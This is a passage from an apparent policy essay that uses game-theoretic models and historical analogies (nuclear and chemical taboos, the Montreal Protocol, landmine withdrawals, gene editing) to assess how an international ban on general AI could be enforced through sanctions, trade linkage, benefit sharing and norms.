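If an outsider tries to build superintelligence, signatories may impose the sanctions described earlier. MIRI's draft also permits force, but only in an emergency or after the alternatives have failed. The attacker must publicly explain its reasons, limit collateral harm and end the attack once the dangerous activity stops. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

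### Would members carry out the threats?

The threat to withhold chips is the most credible because members would lose little besides sales by carrying it out. Each supplier would still be tempted to sell secretly, particularly to an ally.

Sanctions cost more, but the stakes could justify them. With δ at 0.9, a member of the two-state ban would lose 19 if an outsider won, because its payoff would fall from 25 to 6. If sanctions cut the outsider's chance of winning from 30 to 10 percent, they would be worth 3.8 to that member, or about a year and a half of the ban's benefits. But it would gain just as much if the other member imposed equally effective sanctions alone, so each has a reason to leave sanctions to the other. Kaplow (2015) finds that enforcement against states seeking nuclear weapons also depends on which related treaties the violator has joined, because membership helps other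 states judge its preferences. An outsider may therefore hope for lenient treatment.

A threat of force is credible only if the outsider seems dangerous enough. The table shows the highest risk of war that a member with δ = 0.9 would accept in order to strike, assuming a war would leave it with nothing.

| Outsider's chance of winning if nobody acts | If the strike ends the program for good | If it delays the program by two years |
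|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 90% | 68% | 29% |

These figures support the objection that enforcement could cause wars. A member facing an even chance of defeat would accept a 5 percent risk of war to gain two years. If it had to strike every two years for two decades, the chance of at least one war would reach 40 percent.

Mistakes add to the danger. In a model by Bas and Coe, a state that cannot reach a deal watches a rival's nuclear program and attacks when success seems imminent. Because the state sees the program imperfectly, it may start a preventive war by mistake or be surprised by a finished weapon. MIRI's rule that force is a last resort also encourages members to wait, which gives diplomacy more time but leaves less time to check the evidence.

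MIRI replies that governments alarmed by superintelligence might attack one another even without a treaty, and that inspections and dispute procedures would give them alternatives. The risk of war under a treaty should therefore be compared with the risk of war in an uncontrolled race, and nobody has good estimates of either. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* treats even war as acceptable if it prevents extinction, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Treaty members would face a much greater risk in attacking a nuclear-armed outsider, such as Pakistan or North Korea, and might not act until a breakout seemed almost certain to succeed.

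## Can trade and shared benefits hold states in?

Members can also keep a state in the ban by trading with it, paying it or sharing technology with it only while it complies. A state that breaks the ban then loses those benefits too. Economists and political scientists call this issue linkage.

### How one agreement can support another

Suppose a state would gain 8 immediately by breaking the ban and lose 6 in later benefits, both in today's value, so the ban fails. The state also has a trade agreement with the same partner, and would gain 1 and lose 7 by breaking it. The trade agreement has a slack of 6, the amount by which the later loss exceeds the immediate gain.

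Now suppose that breaking either agreement ends both. A state that cheats on one might as well cheat on the other, so it compares a gain of 9 with a loss of 13. It keeps both agreements, even though the ban alone would have failed.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this effect among firms that compete in several markets. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a simple case. Two firms can keep prices high in one market if δ is at least 0.5, but they need a δ of at least 0.71 in a second market where they meet half as often. If a price cut in either market starts a price war in both, a δ of 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both.

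Linkage works here because the loss from cheating in the first market exceeds the temptation to cheat, and the excess can help deter cheating in the second. Linking two identical relationships does not help, because either both already deter cheating on their own or neither has any excess. For example, if two bans each have a temptation of 8 and a loss of 6, linking them produces a total temptation of 16 and a total loss of 12, so both still fail. Bernheim and Whinston call this the "irrelevance result".

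In the running example, the breakthrough described earlier raised the temptation to 15 for one year. With δ at 0.9, a trade agreement with a slack of 1.5 would be enough for the ban to survive it. Linkage helps much less if the temptation keeps growing. At 20 percent growth a year, a slack of 4 would make the ban last only one year longer, and ten more years would take a slack of about 67.

Trade also only partly deters a gamble on outright victory, because a winner might be able to dictate the terms of trade afterward. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to each state and a violator loses it unless it wins. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and victory worth 10 a year, a state complies if its chance of winning is at most 0.24, up from 0.16 without trade, so inspectors would have to stop at least 76 percent of breakouts instead of 84 percent.

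### Is there any slack to borrow?

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, points out that governments choose how far to lower their tariffs. If they have already lowered them as far as the threat of retaliation can sustain, none of that threat is left to enforce anything else. Linking the trade agreement to an unrelated issue then strengthens one agreement at the expense of the other. A ban on general AI might survive, but with higher tariffs. The United States and China already restrict trade for other reasons, and neither can enforce a ban by threatening to withdraw trade it has already stopped.

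Linkage works better for some other pairs of issues. Limão finds that linking two agreements can strengthen both if a state gains less from breaking them together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. An agreement on trade in chips might have this relation to an AI ban, since a breakout is worth less to a state that loses its foreign chips at the same time.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, found another exception, which applies even to identical relationships. Each further loss may hurt a firm or government more than the last, so that losing two relationships hurts more than twice as much as losing one. Suppose a government values the square root of its total yearly payoff, and it has two separate relationships with the payoffs of the running example. Each relationship needs a δ of 0.29 to last if the punishments are separate, but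 only 0.26 if they are linked, so with δ at 0.28 both last only if the punishments are linked.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, also by Spagnolo, concludes that linkage instead weakens enforcement when the issues are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. For example, software that runs only on imported chips is worth little to a state that has already lost the chips, so threatening to withdraw both deters the state less than two separate threats would.

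### When one dispute ends both agreements

Linked agreements can also fail together by accident. In an example from Thomas, two firms cooperate in two markets and stop cooperating in a market after a bad signal, which has a one-in-four chance of occurring in each. If the markets are separate, the chance that cooperation ends in both is 1 in 16. If a bad signal in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance is 7 in 16.

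A ban that only a false alarm could end might last 20 years on average. If the collapse of a trade agreement would also end it, and the agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, that average falls to about seven years.

States can avoid this by linking the agreements in one direction only. A violation of the ban would end the trade agreement, but a trade dispute would leave the ban in place and so couldn't start an AI race. Deterrence would be as strong as before. In the opening example, a state that broke the ban would still gain at most 9 and lose 13, and the trade agreement can enforce itself.

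States would still lose some trade to false alarms under the ban. With δ at 0.9, trade worth 1 a year forever has a present value of 10. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm ends the trade permanently, its value falls to 6.9. If states end trade only after inspectors confirm a violation, and the chance of a false confirmation is 0.5 percent a year, its value is 9.6. Trade penalties are therefore a poor response to an unverified alarm, and states have little reason to link trade to a ban that would hold without it.

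### Sanctions in ozone and climate agreements

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that relies on linked trade. Its parties banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to ban products made with those substances, but never needed to do so. Barrett credits these sanctions with deterring countries from staying out. Once enough countries had joined, the rest preferred to join too, since most of their trading partners were inside. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the parties threatened to restrict its trade, and that also worked.

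According to Barrett, the threat to restrict trade was credible because the restrictions also helped the parties by keeping production from shifting to countries outside the treaty. The treaty also paid poorer countries for the cost of complying, which made the sanctions against countries that stayed out look fair.

Members of a ban on general AI would have a similar reason to restrict trade in chips, since their restraint would achieve little if the chips and laboratories moved to other countries. But far more money is at stake. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, puts the market for the main ozone-depleting chemicals at about $10 billion when countries negotiated the treaty, and Nvidia's stock market value alone at $4 trillion. Yearly sales and a company's value are different measures, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but a ban would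 still require a much larger sacrifice.

Barrett doubted that sanctions could do the same for climate change. Making almost anything causes emissions, and customs officials can't work out how much each imported product caused. To avoid this problem, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club in 2015, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put one flat tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his model of 15 world regions, no ambitious agreement was stable without a tariff. A tariff of a few percent brought nearly every region into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 percent tariff could not keep them all in.

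A flat tariff would be equally simple to use against a state that stayed out of an AI ban. But Nordhaus's result also suggests a limit, because the tariff has to be larger when a treaty asks more of its members. A government that thinks general AI would bring it dominance would give up far more by joining than a country that pays for cleaner power stations.

### Nuclear power in exchange for restraint

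The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use this bargain as the model for an AI agreement. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely.)

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft treaty that did not include this exchange and would only stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many countries objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that didn't. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objecting countries could build a weapon within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology.

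Historians disagree about how much the exchange mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and notes that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty could not have passed without the promise of shared technology. They also cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most suppliers began to make joining a condition of supply.

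Countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to get them, according to several studies that Stafford and Trager cite, though one of these studies also finds that joining the NPT made a weapons program less likely. Civilian uses of AI would probably be harder to separate from dangerous ones. Scher notes that nuclear power is a clearly separate use from nuclear weapons, whereas an AI system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful.

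### Sharing knowledge with a rival

Stafford and Trager model two states that build up AI knowledge, one of which starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and a state benefits more from knowledge its rival lacks. Each discovery also has some chance of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

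In the model's pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share transformative AI itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both race from then on.

The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested knowledge without paying for it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

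Whether the pact holds depends on how far behind the laggard is and how much ordinary discoveries are worth. When these discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, since a laggard with almost no chance of winning either accepts the pact or gives up anyway. When they are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

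In their main example, the pact works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind:

| Laggard's distance behind | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard races, because it has a good chance of winning |
| 2 discoveries | Both keep the pact |
| 3 or more | The leader stops sharing, because the laggard is little threat |

In this example, a discovery the leader already has would earn the laggard 0.45 a period, or about 8.6 in present value. Research has a 40 percent chance of producing one, so it is worth about 3.4 a period, well above its cost of 1 and the expected accident damage of 0.25. The laggard will therefore keep researching, however large the gap. Handing over a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by the same 8.6, so the leader will share only if it might otherwise lose the main prize in a race. The difference between winning and losing that prize is 5 a period.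 When Stafford and Trager lower it to 2, the pact fails at every gap. Higher stakes therefore make this pact easier to sustain, because the leader has more to lose in a race and so more reason to share.

The pact can hold under two kinds of secrecy, particularly when transformative AI is a long way off. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching, although an accident would reveal it. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. This second version can also collapse through bad luck, if the leader makes too few discoveries to have anything left to share.

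Paying the laggard money often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The leader pulls further ahead each year while the laggard stands still, and eventually the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this starts to race before then, and a leader that foresees the race never starts paying. For some parameter values, though, money works and sharing knowledge doesn't.

An indefinite ban changes these results because the leader has to stop too. It can no longer expect to win, so its only reason to share is fear of a race. It also stops making new discoveries to share. If it is five discoveries ahead and shares one a year, it has nothing left to share after five years. The two states are then equals, which in Gan's model is when a breakout is hardest to deter. Both states can foresee this, so compliance may break down earlier.

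Payments, on the other hand, become more promising under a ban. Because the leader also stops advancing, the laggard can still race, so the leader still has a reason to pay it not to.

### What members could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the benefits that could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They warn that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap between rivals and draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

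In Gan's example, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the two states would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter it. By Gan's equations, linking trade to the ban would restore deterrence if the trade were worth about 0.2 to each state over the review period and a violator always lost it, or about 0.4 if a violator could keep it by winning. Chips already in the follower's data centers would work poorly as the linked benefit because a violator would keep them.

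What matters for a ban is therefore whether members can take a benefit back and how much it helps a breakout.

| What members share | Can they withdraw it? | Does it help a breakout? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Only if the recipient cooperates | Yes |
| Research methods | No | Yes |
| Copies of permitted models | Usually not | Yes, as a starting point |
| Remote use of permitted models or chips | Yes, at once | Somewhat, unless providers monitor the use |
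| Medicines and other products of AI | Future supplies only | Hardly |
| Money | Future payments only | Only if it buys AI resources |

Several recent proposals favor technology near the top of this table. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly train a leading model, then pass the chips and models to licensed organizations in participating states. An indefinite ban would forbid the joint model if it amounted to general AI, and the chips would need permanent supervision. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine technology transfer with sharing economic gains and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Transferring technology conflicts with preventing that spread unless the technology is narrow.

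Other proposals fit a ban better. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer money or monitored access to its best models in return for international agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that existing AI would bring benefits even if capabilities stopped advancing, and that an agreement could include sharing those benefits. Medical discoveries could be shared, for example, since a recipient can use a drug without learning how to build the system that found it.

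These benefits deter a violation only if the recipient could not get them anyway. Dennis and colleagues observe that most of the world can already download models close to the best available, so a threat to withdraw access to similar ones would be a weak deterrent. Access would also be of little use to the roughly one third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection.

Money is the most flexible option. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients could spend it on AI resources, but a ban that tracked chip sales would make that difficult. The payments can be small if other penalties back them up. The leader of the newcomer described earlier would cheat despite the threat of a permanent race, but an extra 0.09 a year, paid only while the newcomer complied, would be enough to prevent this. Without that threat, the payment would have to be 2.32 a year.

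### Would members carry out the threat?

A state finds it hard to withdraw a benefit it gives if it values that benefit too. Barrett notes that larger violations call for harsher punishments, which usually do more harm to the punishers as well, so threats to punish the largest violations are often the least believable.

In the running example, with δ at 0.9, a member would lose 19 if a rival won outright. Suppose the member loses 1 a year by cutting off trade. A one-year embargo is then worthwhile if it lowers the violator's chance of winning by at least 5 percentage points, and a permanent one if it lowers that chance by at least 53. An embargo on chips might well meet the one-year threshold, but an embargo on clothing would not. Leaders who expect to leave office soon would be more reluctant to impose an embargo.

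Members can choose penalties that cost them less. A modest tariff raises revenue for the country that imposes it, so it is easier to threaten than an embargo. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body to certify that states meet common standards. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A government that ignored a violation would lose trade itself, so it would have a reason to punish the violator.

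The provider can easily withdraw remote access to AI, but Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that comes to depend on foreign AI would be open to coercion, because the provider could threaten to cut it off over an unrelated dispute. Recipients also have reason to doubt long-term promises of money, since only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Aarne and Petrie describe two ways to protect recipients. Members could load a shared model onto secure chips in the recipient's country, where the giver could neither take it back nor see how the recipient used it. But a benefit that nobody can withdraw gives the recipient no reason to keep complying. Alternatively, each bloc of states could hold the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. This would give weaker states a threat they could use to bargain for slower development or shared technology.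 But a bloc could also use that power in an unrelated dispute.

Regular installments would be safer for both sides, because each risks at most one installment if the other stops cooperating. If a state receives medicines or payments one year at a time, the giver can't take back what it has delivered, but the recipient still has the next year's installment to lose.

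## Can norms and taboos hold where payoffs do not?

Trade and payments change what a state gets for complying. A norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, might restrain a state even when those benefits are too small to secure compliance. Game theorists mostly treat a norm as behavior that self-interested parties keep up because others would punish them for departing from it. Many scholars of international relations think norms also lead governments to dislike the forbidden act itself or stop considering it.

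### Norms that organize punishment

Repeated games have many equilibria, and a norm can settle which one the players expect. It can also lead people who were not harmed to punish violators. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori 1992) extended the folk theorem to communities whose members keep changing partners, where someone who cheats one partner can be punished by others. Cooperation can last even if each member knows only what has happened to them. Anyone who has met a cheater starts to cheat too, and the cheating eventually harms the person who began it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate such "contagion" strategies with large groups, where people know little about each other's past behavior. In small groups, the threat of exclusion can be enough.

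Contagion would be a bad way to enforce an AI ban, because one violation would set off races everywhere. Kandori's other main result suits a treaty better. It covers communities whose members each carry a label, such as a license or a reputation, that changes with their conduct according to fixed rules. A treaty could keep a list of states in good standing. A state would lose its standing by breaking the ban or trading with a violator, and regain it by serving a penalty.

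Extra punishers can make deterrence much stronger. If the temptation is at most 4.8, the threat of a race alone deters the leader described earlier who cares only about time in office. If ten other countries would also permanently stop trading with the violator, and trade with each is worth 0.15 a year to the violator, that limit roughly doubles to 9.5.

But third parties may excuse their allies. A political scientist writing in Lawfare ran survey experiments in the United States and India about hypothetical nuclear attacks on opponents without nuclear weapons. Respondents supported attacks by an allied or partner country at least as much as attacks by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. The United States or China might be just as willing to tolerate an ally's AI program.

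### Norms as a cost

Suppose instead that breaking the ban lowers a state's payoff by n, apart from any response by other states. This loss could come from its leaders' guilt or their shame before their own citizens, but it excludes fear of catastrophe, which is already part of the payoffs. The temptation falls from T − C to T − C − n, so in the running example an n of 0.7 is enough to keep a state in the ban as long as its rival complies, even if they play only once.

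A smaller n still helps. If only the first state to break the ban suffers this penalty, and only once, an n of 0.35 lowers the minimum discount factor at which a grim trigger works from 0.32 to 0.19. Leaders suffer the penalty immediately, so it deters one who is about to leave office as much as one who expects to stay.

The outcome also depends on whether leaders feel the penalty for breaking the taboo when they race in self-defense. The table shows what a state gains or loses by building general AI in the one-round game.

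| Extra cost of building general AI | If the rival complies | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains 0.7 | Gains 0.4 |
| 0.5 in every case | Gains 0.2 | Loses 0.1 |
| 1 in every case | Loses 0.3 | Loses 0.6 |
| 1, but only if the rival complies | Loses 0.3 | Gains 0.4 |

A mild taboo can be worse than none. If it lowers a state's payoff from racing by 0.5 whatever its rival does, the state still gains by cheating, but the rival would now rather wait than race in response, so the threat to race is no longer credible. If the penalty is 1 but disappears once the rival races, the game becomes a trust dilemma, and a state complies only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will.

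A norm would have to be far stronger to stop a gamble on outright victory. With δ at 0.9 and victory worth 10 a year, a breakout with a 30 percent chance of winning is worth 36.5, compared with 25 from the ban. A one-time penalty n would have to be 11.5 to make up the difference, about 16 times what it takes to offset the ordinary temptation.

### How a norm can collapse

Leaders may feel less shame about breaking a rule that others are breaking too. Suppose n is twice the share of ten capable states that comply, so it is 2 when all comply. Nine of the states have temptations spaced evenly from 0.3 to 1.9, the tenth also has a temptation of 1.9, and all ten comply.

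If a breakthrough raises one state's temptation from 1.9 to 2.1, that state leaves and n falls to 1.8. The other state at 1.9 then leaves, which lowers n to 1.6, and the state at 1.7 follows. This continues until every state has left, including the one whose temptation stayed at 0.3.

The outcome depends on how temptation is distributed across states. If eight states had a temptation of 0.7 and two had 1.9, the same breakthrough would lead only those two to cheat. Many treaties could survive that, but two violators might be enough to defeat a ban on general AI. Because n depends on what states believe about each other, a false rumor of widespread cheating could also start a collapse.

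### The case for nuclear and chemical taboos

Constructivists, who argue that shared ideas help determine what states want, have studied why states leave some of their most powerful weapons unused. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) describes the taboo as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. A full taboo is absolute, and people follow it without thinking. Tannenwald says the nuclear norm began as something weaker and became more like a taboo over time.

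Tannenwald's main evidence is that nuclear states held back even when they had no retaliation to fear. The United States held back in its first decade as a nuclear power, when it had a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It also held back in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. She thinks countries without the bomb may have expected such restraint, since several attacked nuclear states.

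Tannenwald also argues that the nuclear taboo changed how people classify weapons and what they expect of a "civilized" state. As a side effect, weapons outside the forbidden class attract less criticism. A taboo on general AI could similarly make permitted systems look acceptable, including narrow ones that help design weapons.

Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asks why chemical weapons carry a moral stigma that many other new weapons do not, and looks for the answer in how people came to interpret them. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, write that gas would have been enormously effective in the Second World War against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands. The United States did not use it, although it faced no threat of retaliation in kind.

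Historians often attribute such restraint partly to armies being unprepared for chemical warfare. Price and Tannenwald reply that the norm helps explain why they were unprepared, since moral and legal opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. A norm could help an AI ban in the same way. If it keeps agencies from planning a breakout, a later leader who wants one has to start without a team or a plan, which gives the other side more time to notice.

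A norm can also survive a violation. After the 2013 chemical attack in Syria, Price (2013) argued that the reaction had strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but international investigators later found that its government had used sarin again in 2017. A norm that leads governments to hide their violations gives little protection against a secret AI program.

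Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how such norms spread. Advocates first persuade some governments. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, including those whose cooperation is essential, others follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. About 60 governments supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and roughly twice as many signed one that December. By this account, a ban on general AI could attract many small countries and still fail to spread further without the United States and China.

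### Was restraint simply convenient?

Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, argue instead that nuclear weapons may have offered too little advantage to be worth using. At various times American leaders had few bombs, doubted that they would work well against the available targets, or worried about how allies would react. The United States also never faced a threat to its vital interests in these cases. If T was no higher than C, American leaders did not need a taboo to keep them from using the weapons.

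Price and Tannenwald accept that the hardest test may never have come. But they point out that American leaders considered using nuclear weapons several times when much less was at stake, a step that would seem unthinkable to most people today. Armed forces have also often judged chemical weapons useful, so uselessness alone doesn't explain the chemical taboo.

Leaders may also have feared that using a nuclear weapon would encourage others to do so later. This reason is selfish, but it only makes sense if there is a pattern of restraint to protect, so it fits Kandori's kind of norm. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation. The history suggests that norms mattered, but we can't tell from it how large n was, because a strong taboo and a weak temptation both lead to non-use.

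### What people say when non-use has a cost

Survey experiments can directly vary the temptation to break a taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, just under a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

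In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested a harder choice. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story about a war that Iran had started. The president could either order an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. Sagan told an audience that approval was about the same when the bomb would kill 100,000 (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

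*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) returns to this scenario with an online survey of 2,957 American adults, conducted in autumn 2024. The survey varied the number of American soldiers expected to die if the ground war continued. When the story gave no number, 13.8 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 soldiers were expected to die, 50 percent did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike.

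For many of these people, n is a cost that a large enough benefit outweighs. For others it may be closer to a true taboo, since half rejected even the smaller strike when the number of American deaths was highest. The 2017 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because approving a president's decision is easier than choosing the strike yourself.

Support for nuclear use also depended on which options people were given. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent when the researchers added the smaller strike. Under an AI ban, advisers could similarly make a limited breakout seem acceptable by presenting it alongside a full race.

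These results don't show that nuclear norms are collapsing. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes an experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco in which Russian opinion on nuclear use against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine. But Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) discuss an erosion of the taboo in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, drawing partly on a national survey in Italy. They argue that ordinary polls capture considered opinions about nuclear weapons in the abstract, while experiments capture emotional reactions to a particular crisis. This difference may help explain why, as Herzog (2026) notes in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, studies find that Western publics both support nuclear strikes and want to abolish nuclear arsenals.

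Ordinary citizens would not make these decisions, and leaders may be more cautious. Still, a leader who expected the public to forgive a violation would have less reason to feel ashamed of it.

### When the threat rose: the landmine withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. That March, the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased.

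For these countries, the norm apparently mattered less than the usefulness of mines against an invasion. Like the state in the last row of the earlier table, they may also have felt little shame about using a weapon that their likely attacker was already using. Some had never been enthusiastic members. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, about 15 years after the treaty opened for signature.

Most of the treaty's more than 160 members stayed in after the withdrawals, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left gave the required six months' notice instead of secretly laying mines. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal while at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

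A country can start buying landmines again with little effect on the rest of the world, but if five frightened countries left a ban on general AI, their neighbors would have to respond at once. MIRI's draft requires longer notice of withdrawal than the landmine treaty does. Even so, the landmine case suggests that a norm could weaken when countries suspect a rival of breakout, which is when the ban would matter most.

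### Cloning and gene-edited children

Human reproductive cloning is an example of restraint in developing a technology, not just in using it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, but no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but there is no binding global treaty, partly because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration instead in 2005.

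The norm against human cloning is weak evidence that a norm can overcome a strong temptation. A government gains no military or economic advantage from a cloned baby, and cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring. The people most tempted are individual doctors and parents, whom governments can punish.

Editing the genes of embryos has clearer attractions, because it might prevent disease and perhaps one day enhance abilities. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost immediately. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

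The reaction showed that the norm had force but came too late to prevent the births. Several scientists outside China had known something of He's plans but had not publicly raised the alarm. A secret AI project could do far more damage before anyone discovered it, and its leaders would have less reason than He did to announce it.

The norm against heritable gene editing remains under pressure. In 2025, three organizations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while American startups announced plans to research it. A norm that rests partly on safety concerns may weaken as the methods become safer. An AI ban that lasts only until development is safe has the same weakness.

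### How common is technological restraint?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often decline to pursue technologies with apparent economic or strategic value. Her examples include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering and some medical research. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that such restraint is more common than people assume and that past cases can inform AI policy.

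Cases of restraint are hard to count. Abandoned projects may leave few records, and people rarely write histories of machines that nobody built, so progress looks unstoppable in lists of famous technologies. A list of abandoned technologies can also mislead, by making restraint look easier than it is, because some would have failed anyway and others cost too much or merely arrived late. To count as restraint, each example would have to show that someone could have built the technology, expected to gain from it, and still chose not to.

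Even then, a technology can count as a success on such a list if most countries decline to develop it, whereas a ban on general AI works only if every capable state declines.

### What would an AI taboo need?

Most taboos scholars have studied forbid using something. The nuclear taboo, for example, has coexisted with thousands of warheads and decades of research to improve them. A ban on general AI would instead make it wrong to build the technology, even for peaceful purposes. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons do forbid development, though the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological one.

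A taboo also needs a line that people can recognize. The line against nuclear weapons covers even small ones, and Price and Tannenwald note that efforts to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes failed despite their practical value. General AI has no such natural boundary. Inspectors can enforce a limit on arithmetic operations, but people are unlikely to feel disgust at a training run that slightly exceeds 10^24 operations. A rule against any unsupervised large training run might gain moral force more easily, since people could condemn the secrecy as well as the computation.

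Violations must also be visible enough for others to condemn. Everyone would know about a nuclear explosion in a war, but a finished AI model can sit in a data center unnoticed. Revulsion would also be harder to arouse, because general AI may arrive as an improved version of products that people already use and like. The nuclear taboo formed after people knew what the weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas an AI taboo would have to form before the disaster it was meant to prevent.

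People with the skills to build general AI could help a ban hold by refusing to work on it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* against making them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. It is encouraging that scientists in the field objected before anyone had made the bacteria, though mirror bacteria offer far less profit and power than general AI.

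A shared professional norm could also improve detection by making staff more willing to report a secret program. For a patient government that valued victory at 10 a year, inspectors had to stop at least 84 percent of breakouts. If a program needed 200 people, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of informing inspectors in time, inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of learning about it. With 50 people, that chance would fall to 39 percent. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would try to hire loyal staff and could replace many of them with AI systems.

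### Do people already oppose building it?

Public opinion offers some support for restraint. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. But the question was abstract, and respondents might answer differently if they believed China was about to build superhuman AI first, just as answers about nuclear weapons change when American soldiers are at risk.

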